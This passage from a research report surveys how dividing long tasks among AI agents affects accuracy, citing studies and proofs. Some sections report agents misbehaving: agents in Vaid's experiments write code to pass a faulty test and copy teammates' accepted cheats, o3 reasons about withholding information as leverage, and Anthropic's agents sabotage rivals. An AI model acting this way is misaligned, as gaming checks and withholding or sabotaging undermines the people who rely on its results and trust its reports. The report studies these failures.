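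The ratios are hard to measure, and Xu and colleagues inferred their relative size from how scores changed with chunk size. The analyst could roughly estimate the ratios by correcting a few rows by hand, giving those rows to the manager, and seeing which errors remain.

One study tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on six kinds of task with 128,000 tokens of input, split into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Chunk size made little difference to simple lookups. Chunking worked better than a single pass for finding numbers, answering questions and summarising. It worked poorly when the models had to name a masked character in a long dialogue, where the clues are spread throughout the text. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens brought little benefit.

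The best chunk size varied by model and task, but a small trial usually found a good one. On one question-answering task, trying each size on five random documents led to the best available score for all three models tested this way, while trying each size on three documents led to a worse choice for every model.

Xu and colleagues also prove that, beyond some length, weaker models reading chunks of a document will beat a stronger model reading all of it. The proof assumes that the stronger model's loss grows faster than linearly with length, while the loss per chunk stays bounded. These assumptions fit the 2024 models they tested. Given GPT-6 Astra's MRCR scores, though, chunking may now win on simple lookups only when documents are longer than most. On tasks that combine many facts, it could still win at shorter lengths.

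### Subagents and models that call themselves

A subagent sees only its assignment and whatever it opens while working. The orchestrator can adjust its plan as reports come back, but it usually has to write out every assignment itself, which is impractical for thousands of small jobs.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) have the model write a program that creates the assignments. Software stores the whole input as a variable outside the model's context, and at first the model sees only a description of it, such as its length and opening text. The model then writes code that searches the input, cuts it up and, if needed, calls a model on each piece in a loop. The code stores the answers in other variables, and only a short excerpt of anything it prints enters the main model's context. For the hospital job, a few lines of code could send each report to a separate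 model call, collect the 400 cells and add up the deficits.

A model called by another model can make calls of its own. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the result as a stack in which the running model is given only its own subproblem and returns only its answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on four kinds of long input, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the calls. The research questions required finding facts across 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million tokens). The counting task (131,000 tokens) required classifying nearly every line, and the pairs task (32,000 tokens) required comparing nearly every pair of lines. Scores are out of 100.

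| Method | Questions about code | Research questions | Counting | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input in context | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Input as a variable, no calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Most of the gain on the first two tasks came from keeping the input outside the context. On those tasks, a single model with no helpers came within four points of the version with one level of calls to helpers. Calls mattered more on the counting and pairs tasks, because a program can't classify a line by its meaning. Without calls, the model used keyword searches instead and did worse at counting than when it read the whole input.

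The comparison is somewhat unfair to compaction because, to save money, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the family, write the summaries that GPT-5 then answered from. A stronger summariser might have narrowed the gap on the research questions.

Recursion can also lower scores. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, allowing a second level of calls cut the counting score from 48 to 26, a drop that Zhang and colleagues attribute to coding errors that spread to the calls. In another test, on long chains of linked problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% without recursion and 50.6% with it, but its score on the maths problems fell from 26% to 5.6%. Hints about how to divide the problems raised the overall score to 65.6% and the maths score to 32%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on whether the model, or someone helping it, finds a good way to split the work.

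### One agent that clears its own context

A single agent can also work in a series of short contexts. Developers use several methods, often together:

- *Compaction* replaces the history with a summary.
- *Trimming* deletes old tool results, such as web pages, but keeps recent ones.
- *Folding* gives a subtask its own temporary stretch of context. When the agent finishes the subtask, the program removes the intermediate steps and keeps a short report of the result.
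- *Notes in files* let the agent save findings outside its context and reopen them when it needs them.
- *Instructions loaded on demand* sit in separate files with short descriptions. The agent opens the rules about currency when it fills in the deficits, and the rules about layout when it writes the summary.

Compaction is simple, but the agent has to decide what matters before it knows what it will need. For example, a footnote about a merger may look unimportant until a second hospital reports the same ward. With files, the agent can go back to the original text if it remembers that the text exists and what to look for. Loading instructions on demand has a similar weakness, because an agent that never opens the currency file can't follow its rules.

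Just storing the input in a file can make a large difference. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1 on the same four tasks. With the text pasted into the prompt, it scored 12 on the questions about code and 0 on the research questions, partly because the text did not fit. With the text in a file, it scored 62 and 84. Its score on the pairs task rose only from 0.1 to 6.5.

Folding comes closest to having a second agent. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the agent has one command to start a branch for a subtask and another to return with a message. The branch begins with a copy of the main thread, so it includes what the agent has learned so far, whereas a typical subagent starts with only its assignment. Sun and colleagues describe folding as a form of multi-agent system in which the agents take turns.

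The tests used an open model with 36 billion parameters on 150 research questions and 500 software repairs. The folding agent could hold 32,000 tokens at a time and open up to ten branches, for a total of about 327,000 tokens. The comparison agent kept its whole history in a single context of the same total size.

| Agent | Research questions solved | Software repairs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 47.8% | 55.2% |
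| Full history, after training | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Compaction, after training | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Folding, after training | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Before training, folding did worse than keeping everything in context. The training rewarded correct answers and penalised the agent for doing bulky work in the main thread or straying from a branch's subtask. After training, the main thread held about 8,000 tokens on average, while the agent processed more than 100,000 in total. Folding then led by eight points on the research questions, but by only three tasks out of 500 on the repairs.

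Sun and colleagues also trained a version that ran several branches at once. It read an average of 110 web pages, compared with 80 for the version that ran one branch at a time, but solved about the same share of the research questions (61.3%). A single agent that resets its context can thus get much of the accuracy that a second agent would bring.

Folding also helped when the agent had to answer many questions at once. Sun and colleagues combined up to 50 easy questions into a single request, and folding's advantage over the full-history agent grew with the number of questions. With 50 questions, the folding agent opened about 33 branches, though it had trained on requests with at most ten questions.

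### Agents that give up early

In long web searches, a full context can make an agent stop too soon. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, tested four open models (GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5) on three benchmarks whose questions take many searches to answer. An AI judge sorted the runs by how they ended: the agent gave up, answered but expressed doubts, answered confidently, or ran out of turns or context without answering.

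As runs grew longer, accuracy dropped sharply and more agents gave up or gave a wrong answer with stated doubts, long before their context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens were full. On BrowseComp, the hardest of the three benchmarks, these two outcomes made up 58% of all GLM-4.7's runs and 53% of Qwen3.5's. They were also common among a model's failures on questions it answered correctly in at least 80% of its runs, so the questions were not simply too hard.

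Long runs tend to involve harder searches, which could explain the pattern on its own. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, Xia and colleagues had a model label each step as struggling or not. Agents that had struggled more were generally more likely to give up than others with runs of similar length, and agents with longer runs were generally more likely to give up than others that had struggled equally. Telling agents to keep searching barely helped. GLM-4.7's rate of giving up on BrowseComp fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%. Having failed searches in its context seems to make an agent less likely to keep searching, much as earlier wrong sums led to more wrong sums in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. If so, an agent that has failed to find several hospitals' infection rates may be too quick to enter "not reported" for the next one.

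Xia and colleagues then compared seven ways of managing context on two of the models. The table gives average accuracy over the three benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| Summarise at a set length | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| Summarise every ten turns | 60.7% | 58.2% |
| Summarise when the agent is struggling | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| At a set length, drop all tool results but the last | 60.3% | 59.5% |
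| Keep results from the latest three turns | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Latest three turns, plus summaries at a set length | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| Send subtasks to subagents | 64.9% | 57.5% |

All seven methods beat keeping everything in context, and most of the differences among them are small. Repeating a benchmark run typically changed a method's accuracy by one to five points, so the ranking is uncertain.

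More searching probably explains part of the gain. On BrowseComp, Qwen3.5 made about 22 tool calls per question when it kept everything in its context and 57 with subagents. With subagents, fewer runs ended with the agent giving up, but 30% hit the limit of 100 turns without an answer. On the benchmark where agents gave up least often, running the plain agent several times and voting on the answer matched or beat the best of these methods for the same number of tool calls.

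Xia and colleagues conclude that subagents suit models with strong agentic ability and that simpler methods suit weaker ones. GLM-5.0 fits this pattern, scoring 44.6% on BrowseComp when it kept everything in context, 54.2% with trimming and summaries, and 60.0% with subagents. But the evidence comes from only three models, and Qwen3.5 beat GLM-4.7 by just 2.6 points when both kept everything, so some other difference between them, such as how well each writes assignments, could explain the result. The study also left out closed models because their developers usually hide the reasoning that the judge needs to read.

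### A million moves without an error

The most extreme form of decomposition gives each model call a single step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call received a strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of every disk, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The program inserted these into the next prompt, so the context stayed the same size from the first move to the last.

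Short contexts alone would not have been enough, because even rare errors compound over a million moves. For each move, the program therefore kept asking for answers until one had *k* more votes than any other. If a call is right with probability *p*, there is a single rival answer and the errors are independent, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 99.9%, the chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 35% if *k* = 2 and about 99.9% if *k* = 3. Meyerson and colleagues used *k* = 3 and GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not write out its reasoning before answering. Its error rate on single moves was low enough that a larger model would have cost much more for no benefit.

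The program also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones. Errors were not fully independent, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting, but discarding suspect answers made the errors less correlated.

*LEAD* (2026) calls the one-step method "atomic decomposition" and uses it as a baseline on the Tower of Hanoi and on a puzzle about swapping coloured pieces. Without voting, one mistake can spoil every later move, because a call that receives a wrong position has no history to check it against.

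Few analytic tasks meet the conditions that MAKER needs. In the 20-disk puzzle, the position of the disks is short and contains everything that matters, and the prompt included the strategy. Each move had one right answer that a program could match exactly, and the model was much more likely to give that answer than any other. A reconciliation of hospital accounts has none of these properties. The analyst can't list all the steps in advance, a detail from the third report may not matter until the thirtieth, and two sound decisions about the merger may differ in wording, so a program can't match them exactly. Extracting the 400 cells is closer, since most have one right answer, but those steps are already independent of one another.

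Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested agents on carrying out a plan, not devising one. In early experiments, they also had agents propose and vote on ways to split a problem, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be split into steps this small.

### Which tasks a team can split efficiently

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues analyse this mathematically, modelling agents as idealised versions of the neural networks behind language models. They divide an input of length *N* equally among *w* agents, which exchange short messages. They measure total computation, communication, and the number of steps that must happen one after another (a stand-in for waiting time).

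For every task considered, a single agent can carry out any team's procedure by playing each agent in turn, with the same total computation up to a constant factor. In this theoretical model, teams can therefore save time, but no more than a constant factor of computation. The proof concerns what a language model could compute, not how often a real one makes mistakes. An agent that played forty readers in one context would face the degradation that decomposition is meant to avoid, though folding or compaction would let it clear its context between roles.

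The tasks fall into three groups:

- *Looking up a fact* needs almost no communication. Each agent searches its own chunk, and the one that finds the answer reports it. The team can cover a longer input but finishes no sooner, because the idealised model can already find a fact in one step.
- *Tracking a running state*, such as a total, gets faster with more agents but needs more messages. It takes about *N*/*w* + log *w* steps.
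- *Following a chain of facts* with *k* links needs about *k* messages and, in the worst case, saves no time. Each link may be in a different agent's chunk, so nobody can look up the next one until the last has arrived.

The hospital job contains all three kinds of task. Finding one infection rate is a lookup. Adding up forty deficits is the second kind. Eight agents can add five each and then combine their subtotals in pairs over three rounds, which takes about eight steps instead of forty. Finding out which hospital took over a ward, which group owns that hospital and what deficit the group reported means following a chain of three facts.

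Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested the predictions with two Llama models. On lookups in texts of up to 100,000 words, Llama 3.3 70B stayed almost perfect when it read the text in chunks, while voting among agents that each read the whole text failed at some lengths and positions. Combining partial results in pairs worked best for deciding whether a string had an odd or even number of ones. On chains of facts, passing each link to the team in turn usually beat voting, especially on longer chains, but voting sometimes did better on chains of four links. The team needed several rounds, and an error in any of them could make the answer wrong.

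They also warn that when many readers report to one manager, the manager can end up with the long context instead. Forty rows of ten facts are easy to merge, but forty ten-page summaries would come to about 270,000 tokens at 500 words a page, half the length of the original reports. They suggest merging in stages, so that each manager combines a few summaries and passes a shorter one up.

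## What goes wrong when agents hand work to one another

Suppose two of the forty hospitals each ran an operating deficit of €5 million before receiving a government grant of €3 million. The subagent that reads the first report leaves out the grant and returns a deficit of €5 million. The subagent that reads the second counts the grant as income and returns a deficit of €2 million. Either choice is defensible, but neither subagent mentions it because nothing in a single report shows that there was a choice to make. The lead agent receives two figures in the same format and wrongly ranks the first hospital as being in worse financial shape.

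*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) recorded a failure of this kind. Two copies of a model had to agree on every move through a small maze, with each seeing only about half of the squares. In one run with Grok 3, the first agent gave positions as row then column without saying so, and the second used column then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) look the same in either order, so the mismatch was not obvious. Nearly all of the 32 models tested did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. Giving one agent both half-maps significantly hurt only about a third of the models, so most of the difficulty came from the conversation.

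### Cognition's case for one continuous context

The best-known argument against splitting work this way is *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Its example is a hypothetical team of agents asked to copy the video game Flappy Bird. One subagent builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that moves wrongly, and a final agent has to combine them.

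Sending both subagents the original request does not fully solve the problem, because the lead's earlier conversation and tool results may also affect what the request means. Even if both receive the lead's whole record, neither can see the other's work, so the bird and the background may clash in style. Yan concludes that agents should share full records rather than single messages, and that every action carries implicit decisions, which cause trouble when they conflict. Leaving out the grant is an example of an implicit decision.

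Yan therefore recommended a single agent working step by step. If a task outgrew the context window, another model would do the compaction, though Yan acknowledged that good compaction is hard to build. Yan was still arguing against using teams of agents for coding that September, according to jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025).

By April 2026 Cognition was running teams itself. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, describes arrangements in which other agents advise or review while only one agent writes:

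- A reviewing agent reads the code that Devin has written. It finds two bugs per proposed change on average, about 58% of them severe, and works best when it starts with none of the coding agent's history.
- A cheaper model can consult a stronger one. This worked poorly when the cheaper model could not tell when it needed help, but it worked well between leading models from different companies.
- A manager agent can split a large job among other Devins. Early managers gave over-detailed instructions about code they barely knew and assumed that the other agents shared their knowledge. Agents also did not pass on discoveries that affected one another's work unless Cognition built in ways to make them do so.

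Yan still thinks that swarms of agents writing in parallel rarely work. The observations come from a vendor describing its own product, and they include no count of the reviewer's false alarms and no comparison with a single agent given the same resources. The line between reading and writing is also less clear in analysis than in programming. Extracting a deficit looks like reading, but the subagent that left out the grant made a decision that affected the whole table.

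### What failed runs have in common

Cemri and Pan (2025) led the best-known attempt to classify the failures of agent teams, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Their team collected 1,642 traces, or records of runs, from seven frameworks for building teams. They sorted the failures into 14 types, a scheme they call MAST, in three classes:

- *System design* accounts for about 44% of the failures. An agent disobeys the task specification, for example, or repeats steps it has already done.
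- *Misalignment between agents* accounts for about 32%. An agent fails to ask for clarification or ignores what another agent has told it.
- *Verification* accounts for about 24%. The team stops too early, or checks its result badly or not at all.

Human raters applied the scheme consistently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). A language model that did the labelling reached 0.77, and agreement on new systems was 0.79.

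These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how often teams fail or whether a single agent would have failed less often. An agent working alone can also repeat a step or disobey its instructions. Only the second class of failure is clearly specific to teams.

The usual objection to MAST is that its systems ran on models such as GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. Cemri and Pan argue that better models will not be enough, and report that changes to system design raised success by 9.4 points in one case and 15.6 in another. These gains show that design mattered for those models, but not how much it matters for later ones.

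The seven frameworks also mostly let agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that keep their contexts private. Some MAST types, such as repeated steps and lost conversation history, have no counterpart there. Failing to ask for clarification is more serious, and there are new types, such as agents never discovering that another agent has a useful capability.

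### Conflicts that vanish on the way to the lead

MAST labels whole runs, but researchers can also follow a single fact through a team. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 11 legal tasks in which agents read a set of documents and report warning signs. They planted 73 conflicts by changing a recurring number in some documents but not others, so that two files might give different revenue for the same company and year.

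GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 did every task twice under each of three arrangements, on similar budgets. In the first, one agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent could read documents itself and could also create workers. In the third, the lead could not open the documents and had to divide them among workers. The table gives shares of the 438 chances to catch a conflict.

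| | One agent | Workers optional | Workers required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both figures reached the lead | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Teams that had to use workers read the most but flagged the fewest conflicts. Between them, the workers read both conflicting figures in 301 cases but reported both in only 106. A worker that sees only one of two conflicting revenue figures has no reason to think it notable. When the same worker read both figures, the team flagged 34% of the conflicts, compared with 23% for a single agent on the same cases. When different workers read them, the team flagged 10% and the single agent 19%.

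The loss between reading and reporting is large and clear, but the overall ranking is less certain. The difference between 16.2% and 13.2% is 13 conflicts (71 against 58), from only 11 tasks. Much of the advantage of optional workers came from Haiku, which created workers in every run and nearly doubled its detection rate. The two GPT models used workers in fewer than half of their runs, and those workers reported almost none of the pairs. Compulsory delegation also combined several restrictions, so the experiment can't show whether the damage came from splitting the documents or from barring the lead from reading them.

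The single agents also missed most of the conflicts, even though they had both figures in context half the time.

### Agents that talk without coordinating

*CooperBench* (2026) found that two agents did much worse on programming tasks than one agent with the same total workload, even though the two could talk freely. This suggests that incomplete summaries are not the only problem. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), the benchmark has more than 650 tasks in four programming languages, and the researchers chose tasks whose two halves could easily conflict. Each agent could edit code, run commands and message its partner at any time, and the researchers then merged and tested the two versions of the code.

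The best coding agents lost nearly half of their capability when paired, and messaging made almost no difference. In one exchange, an agent warned its partner that adding a particular section would cause a merge conflict. The partner acknowledged the warning and added the section anyway. Agents also sent repetitive status updates, left questions unanswered and did not do what they had promised. The tasks make conflicts likely, so the result is weak evidence about work that divides cleanly, such as reading forty separate reports.

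Some agents hold back information even when sharing it carries no penalty. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a simple 20-round game. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed pieces of information that other agents held. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the researchers instructed all the agents to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that asked for everything, answered every request and submitted finished tasks completed about 204 tasks per game.

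Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. If a program sends all the requests, an agent that still does badly is probably not answering them. If a program answers all the requests, an agent that does badly is failing to ask for what it needs or to submit its work. The table shows completed tasks as a share of the ideal.

| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
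|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

OpenAI's o3 played almost perfectly when it didn't have to answer anyone, so it understood the game. It wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage in about 39% of its private reasoning notes, while Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to cooperate is weaker. It answered 95% of requests in the normal game, so its collapse when requests were automated may have been a reaction to the number of requests.

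Groups of agents can also choose wrongly when the facts are split among their members. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were scattered among them. Across 400 discussions per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although one agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. In the hospital job, the agent that knows about the merger has to mention it and not drop the point when the others' figures seem to agree.

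### Taking over another model's work

Handing over the full record, as Yan first advised, has its own drawback when the two agents differ in ability. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had one model start a software repair and another finish it. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger Sol, on 500 tasks and 58,000 runs. The second model always received the edited files, along with anything from the first model's full history to nothing more.

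The table shows how much of the quality gap between the weaker and the stronger model each handoff closed. At 0% the pair did no better than the weaker model alone, and at 100% it matched the stronger one.

| What the second model received | Weak to strong, Claude | Weak to strong, GPT | Strong to weak, Claude | Strong to weak, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the first model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
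| Summary by the second model | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| Edited files only | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

A strong model taking over from a weaker one did better without the earlier history, but a weak model taking over from a stronger one needed it. When Claude Opus took over from Claude Haiku, giving it the full history cost an average of $1.61 per task, while discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus cost $0.90 and solved more tasks. Wrong turns in the history may anchor the second model, much as earlier mistakes made further mistakes more likely in the sums that Sinha and colleagues studied.

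The pattern depends on the task. In web searches, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 96% of the gap when it worked from Luna's full history, perhaps because pages already found are useful no matter which model found them. Ganz and colleagues ran each repair once per condition, so they measured accuracy but not run-to-run consistency. Their figures also combine the harm of losing information with the benefit of a shorter context. Anchan and Sen separate these two effects in a formal definition of handoff loss.

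### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents can pass on bad habits along with their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

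When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing these cheats in the record.

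Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat a cheat's acceptance as permission to copy it. The same cheat spread much less when the record labelled it rejected or gave it no label. But the record also showed agents a method that worked when every honest solution failed, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats.

Cheating also spread when no cheat was labelled as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped, but far less when the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

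Cheating was less likely to persist across handoffs. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated. A short handoff can therefore lose bad habits as well as useful details.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one impossible test. Models also differed greatly in how they behaved. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. For the analyst, the most similar risk is a format checker that rejects empty cells. If one agent fills a gap with an estimate and the checker accepts it, other agents that can see the shared table may start doing the same.

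### What better protocols, notes and models can fix

Many of these experiments used older models, sparse instructions or tasks designed to cause conflict, so developers could arguably prevent much of the damage. Simple fixes do reduce some failures. In Yadav and colleagues' game, explicitly telling agents to request what they needed, answer requests and submit at once doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83%. A small bonus for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, but only to about half of the ideal.

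Assigning job titles helped much less. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Neither prescribing teams nor designating a chief executive made much difference, and all the games were bad. Telling agents what to do next seems to help more than telling them who is in charge, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

Fuller notes address only part of the loss that Zhang and colleagues found. The final report flagged 52 of 72 conflicts when a single worker had given the lead both conflicting figures, but only 6 of 35 when the figures came from different workers. The first rate is probably inflated, because a worker that reports both figures may already have noticed the conflict. Even so, the lead has to compare the notes it receives. Zhang and colleagues did not test report formats that keep figures comparable, such as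 requiring workers to state each deficit's period, source and treatment of grants.

A subagent can't report a merger that its own document never mentions, whatever format it is given. Overlapping assignments could help, as could letting the lead agent open the reports itself, which the optional arrangement that did best allowed. In the maze task, having a stronger model handle the first few turns before a weaker one took over closed much of the gap, so agreeing on conventions early may be worthwhile.

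Newer models handle several of these problems better. In Anthropic's game experiment with 80 agents, those running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes but merged few of them, while agents running on newer models merged most of theirs. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did this largely by keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged their changes.

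In another test, Anthropic told three agents to each convert the same program into a different language, without mentioning the other agents. Agents from every model sabotaged their rivals, but 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

Anthropic concludes that coordination does not follow automatically from greater intelligence. Its results show large but uneven gains between generations, since the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. Yadav and colleagues found no link between general ability and cooperation, though they tested only eight models, all from 2025. The Stanford researchers want developers to train agents specifically for teamwork. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that they will, because developers now often coordinate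 agents by fixing their roles in code.

Copies of one model also share its defaults. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. If all forty subagents count grants as income when the analyst wanted them left out, comparing their answers won't reveal the mistake.

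## When dividing the work pays: a model and a test

Dividing a long task gives each agent less to read, but every handoff can lose information. One published proof shows that a team can never beat a single agent that has the same information and uses it perfectly. Another, based on different assumptions, shows that a team's advantage grows without limit as the task gets longer. A model that Anchan and Sen published in October 2026 includes both effects and estimates how long a task must be before division helps. This work mostly concerns accuracy, and none of it tests whether repeated runs agree.

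### Why an ideal single agent can't lose

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the fact that a team's messages come from the evidence. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages the team's agents pass on. If the agents work only from *C*, then *M* is a function of *C*, perhaps with some randomness. The proof has three steps:

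1. Processing data cannot add information about anything outside the data. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. The messages therefore hold at most as much information about the answer as the context does, or *I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*).
2. Suppose someone has a method for answering from the messages. A reader with the whole context can copy it by writing the same messages and then applying the same method, so it makes the same errors at the same rate.
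3. The reader with the whole context can also use other methods. Its lowest possible error rate is therefore no higher than that of a reader who sees only the messages.

For the hospital job, this means an ideal lead agent that sees only the forty rows cannot beat an ideal agent that reads the forty reports, because the second agent could write out the rows itself. The second agent might also notice a merger that the rows leave out.

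The proof applies only when the team's agents see nothing that the single agent lacks. The guarantee no longer holds if subagents open reports that the single agent never opens. The proof also doesn't account for a token budget, because it assumes an ideal reader that draws every conclusion its context supports, however much reasoning a real model would need to do so.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves the related result that when every agent has the same evidence, exchanging messages adds no information about the answer. He notes that this result, too, applies only to ideal readers. Real models often improve when they use more computation on the same evidence, and debate is one way to do that. Messages can matter much more when the evidence is split among the agents. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss and must say whether the total number of heads is odd. Any one or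 two of the tosses give no information about the answer, but all three determine it.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, divide a planner's risk of error into the minimum risk that the available information allows and the extra risk from using that information badly. Reviewing the same reports again can reduce only the extra risk, while opening another source can also reduce the minimum. Tran and Kiela's proof compares minimum risks, so it applies to a real single agent only if that agent's extra risk is zero, a condition Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization".

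### What changes when the reader is not ideal

Tran and Kiela then relax the condition by replacing *C* with a degraded version, as if someone had deleted, masked or swapped some of the text. They show that the single agent's lowest possible error rate cannot fall as the damage gets worse. The inequality still guarantees that the team's messages hold no more information than the intact context, but they may hold more than the degraded one, so a team can outperform the single agent if its members read their shorter texts well enough. In Tran and Kiela's tests, the team was clearly ahead only with 70% of the context's tokens masked or replaced.

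The researchers set the amount of damage themselves, and it does not depend on how much the agent has read. The relaxed argument therefore explains why a team might outperform a single agent, but not how long a task must be before it does.

Real models can fall far short of an ideal reader. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a small Qwen model chose its next target and the kind of action to take. The model was given only its own limited view, that view plus the full context, or that view plus a short message from a much larger model that had seen the full context. The table shows how often it chose correctly in each case.

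| What the small model saw | ContextBench (finding relevant code) | ToolSandbox (using tools) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own view only | 63.3% | 88.9% |
| Full context | 29.4% | 90.3% |
| Message from a larger model | 77.5% | 65.3% |
| Message from a model of its own size | 56.5% | 91.7% |

On ContextBench, the full context cut the small model's accuracy by more than half, whereas an ideal reader would never do worse with more text. The messages did not reliably help either, since the larger model's messages raised accuracy on one benchmark and lowered it on the other, and the smaller model's did the reverse. The ToolSandbox figures come from only 72 decisions.

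Xie and colleagues also prove that a message can contain everything the reader needs, yet the reader may still have to guess, even if it would make no mistakes with the original text. This happens when the reader can't use the form in which the message presents the facts. A handoff note therefore has to be complete and in a form that the agent reading it can use.

### The proof that teams win on long tasks

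Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, reach the opposite conclusion for teams that debate. They describe a task by its depth *d*, the number of steps in sequence, and its width *w*, the number of different skills that each step requires. If an agent applies each skill correctly with probability *q*, it gets a step right with probability *s* = *qʷ*. On a team, *N* agents attempt each step, and if at least one gets it right, an aggregator picks a correct attempt with probability *r*. The chances of completing the whole task are:

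single agent: *sᵈ*

team: [*r*(1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)]ᵈ

If the team is even slightly better at each step, its relative advantage grows without limit as depth increases. Greater width also favours the team, because a lower *s* makes extra attempts more valuable, but this benefit levels off at any given depth. Tang and colleagues' printed definition applies *r* once for the whole task, but their proofs apply it at every step, and Anchan and Sen take the per-step version to be the intended one.

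Suppose each agent gets a step right 90% of the time, the team has three agents, and the aggregator's *r* is 98%. The last column gives the result if the aggregator chooses only once, among three finished answers.

| Steps | Single agent | Team, choosing after every step | Team, choosing among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
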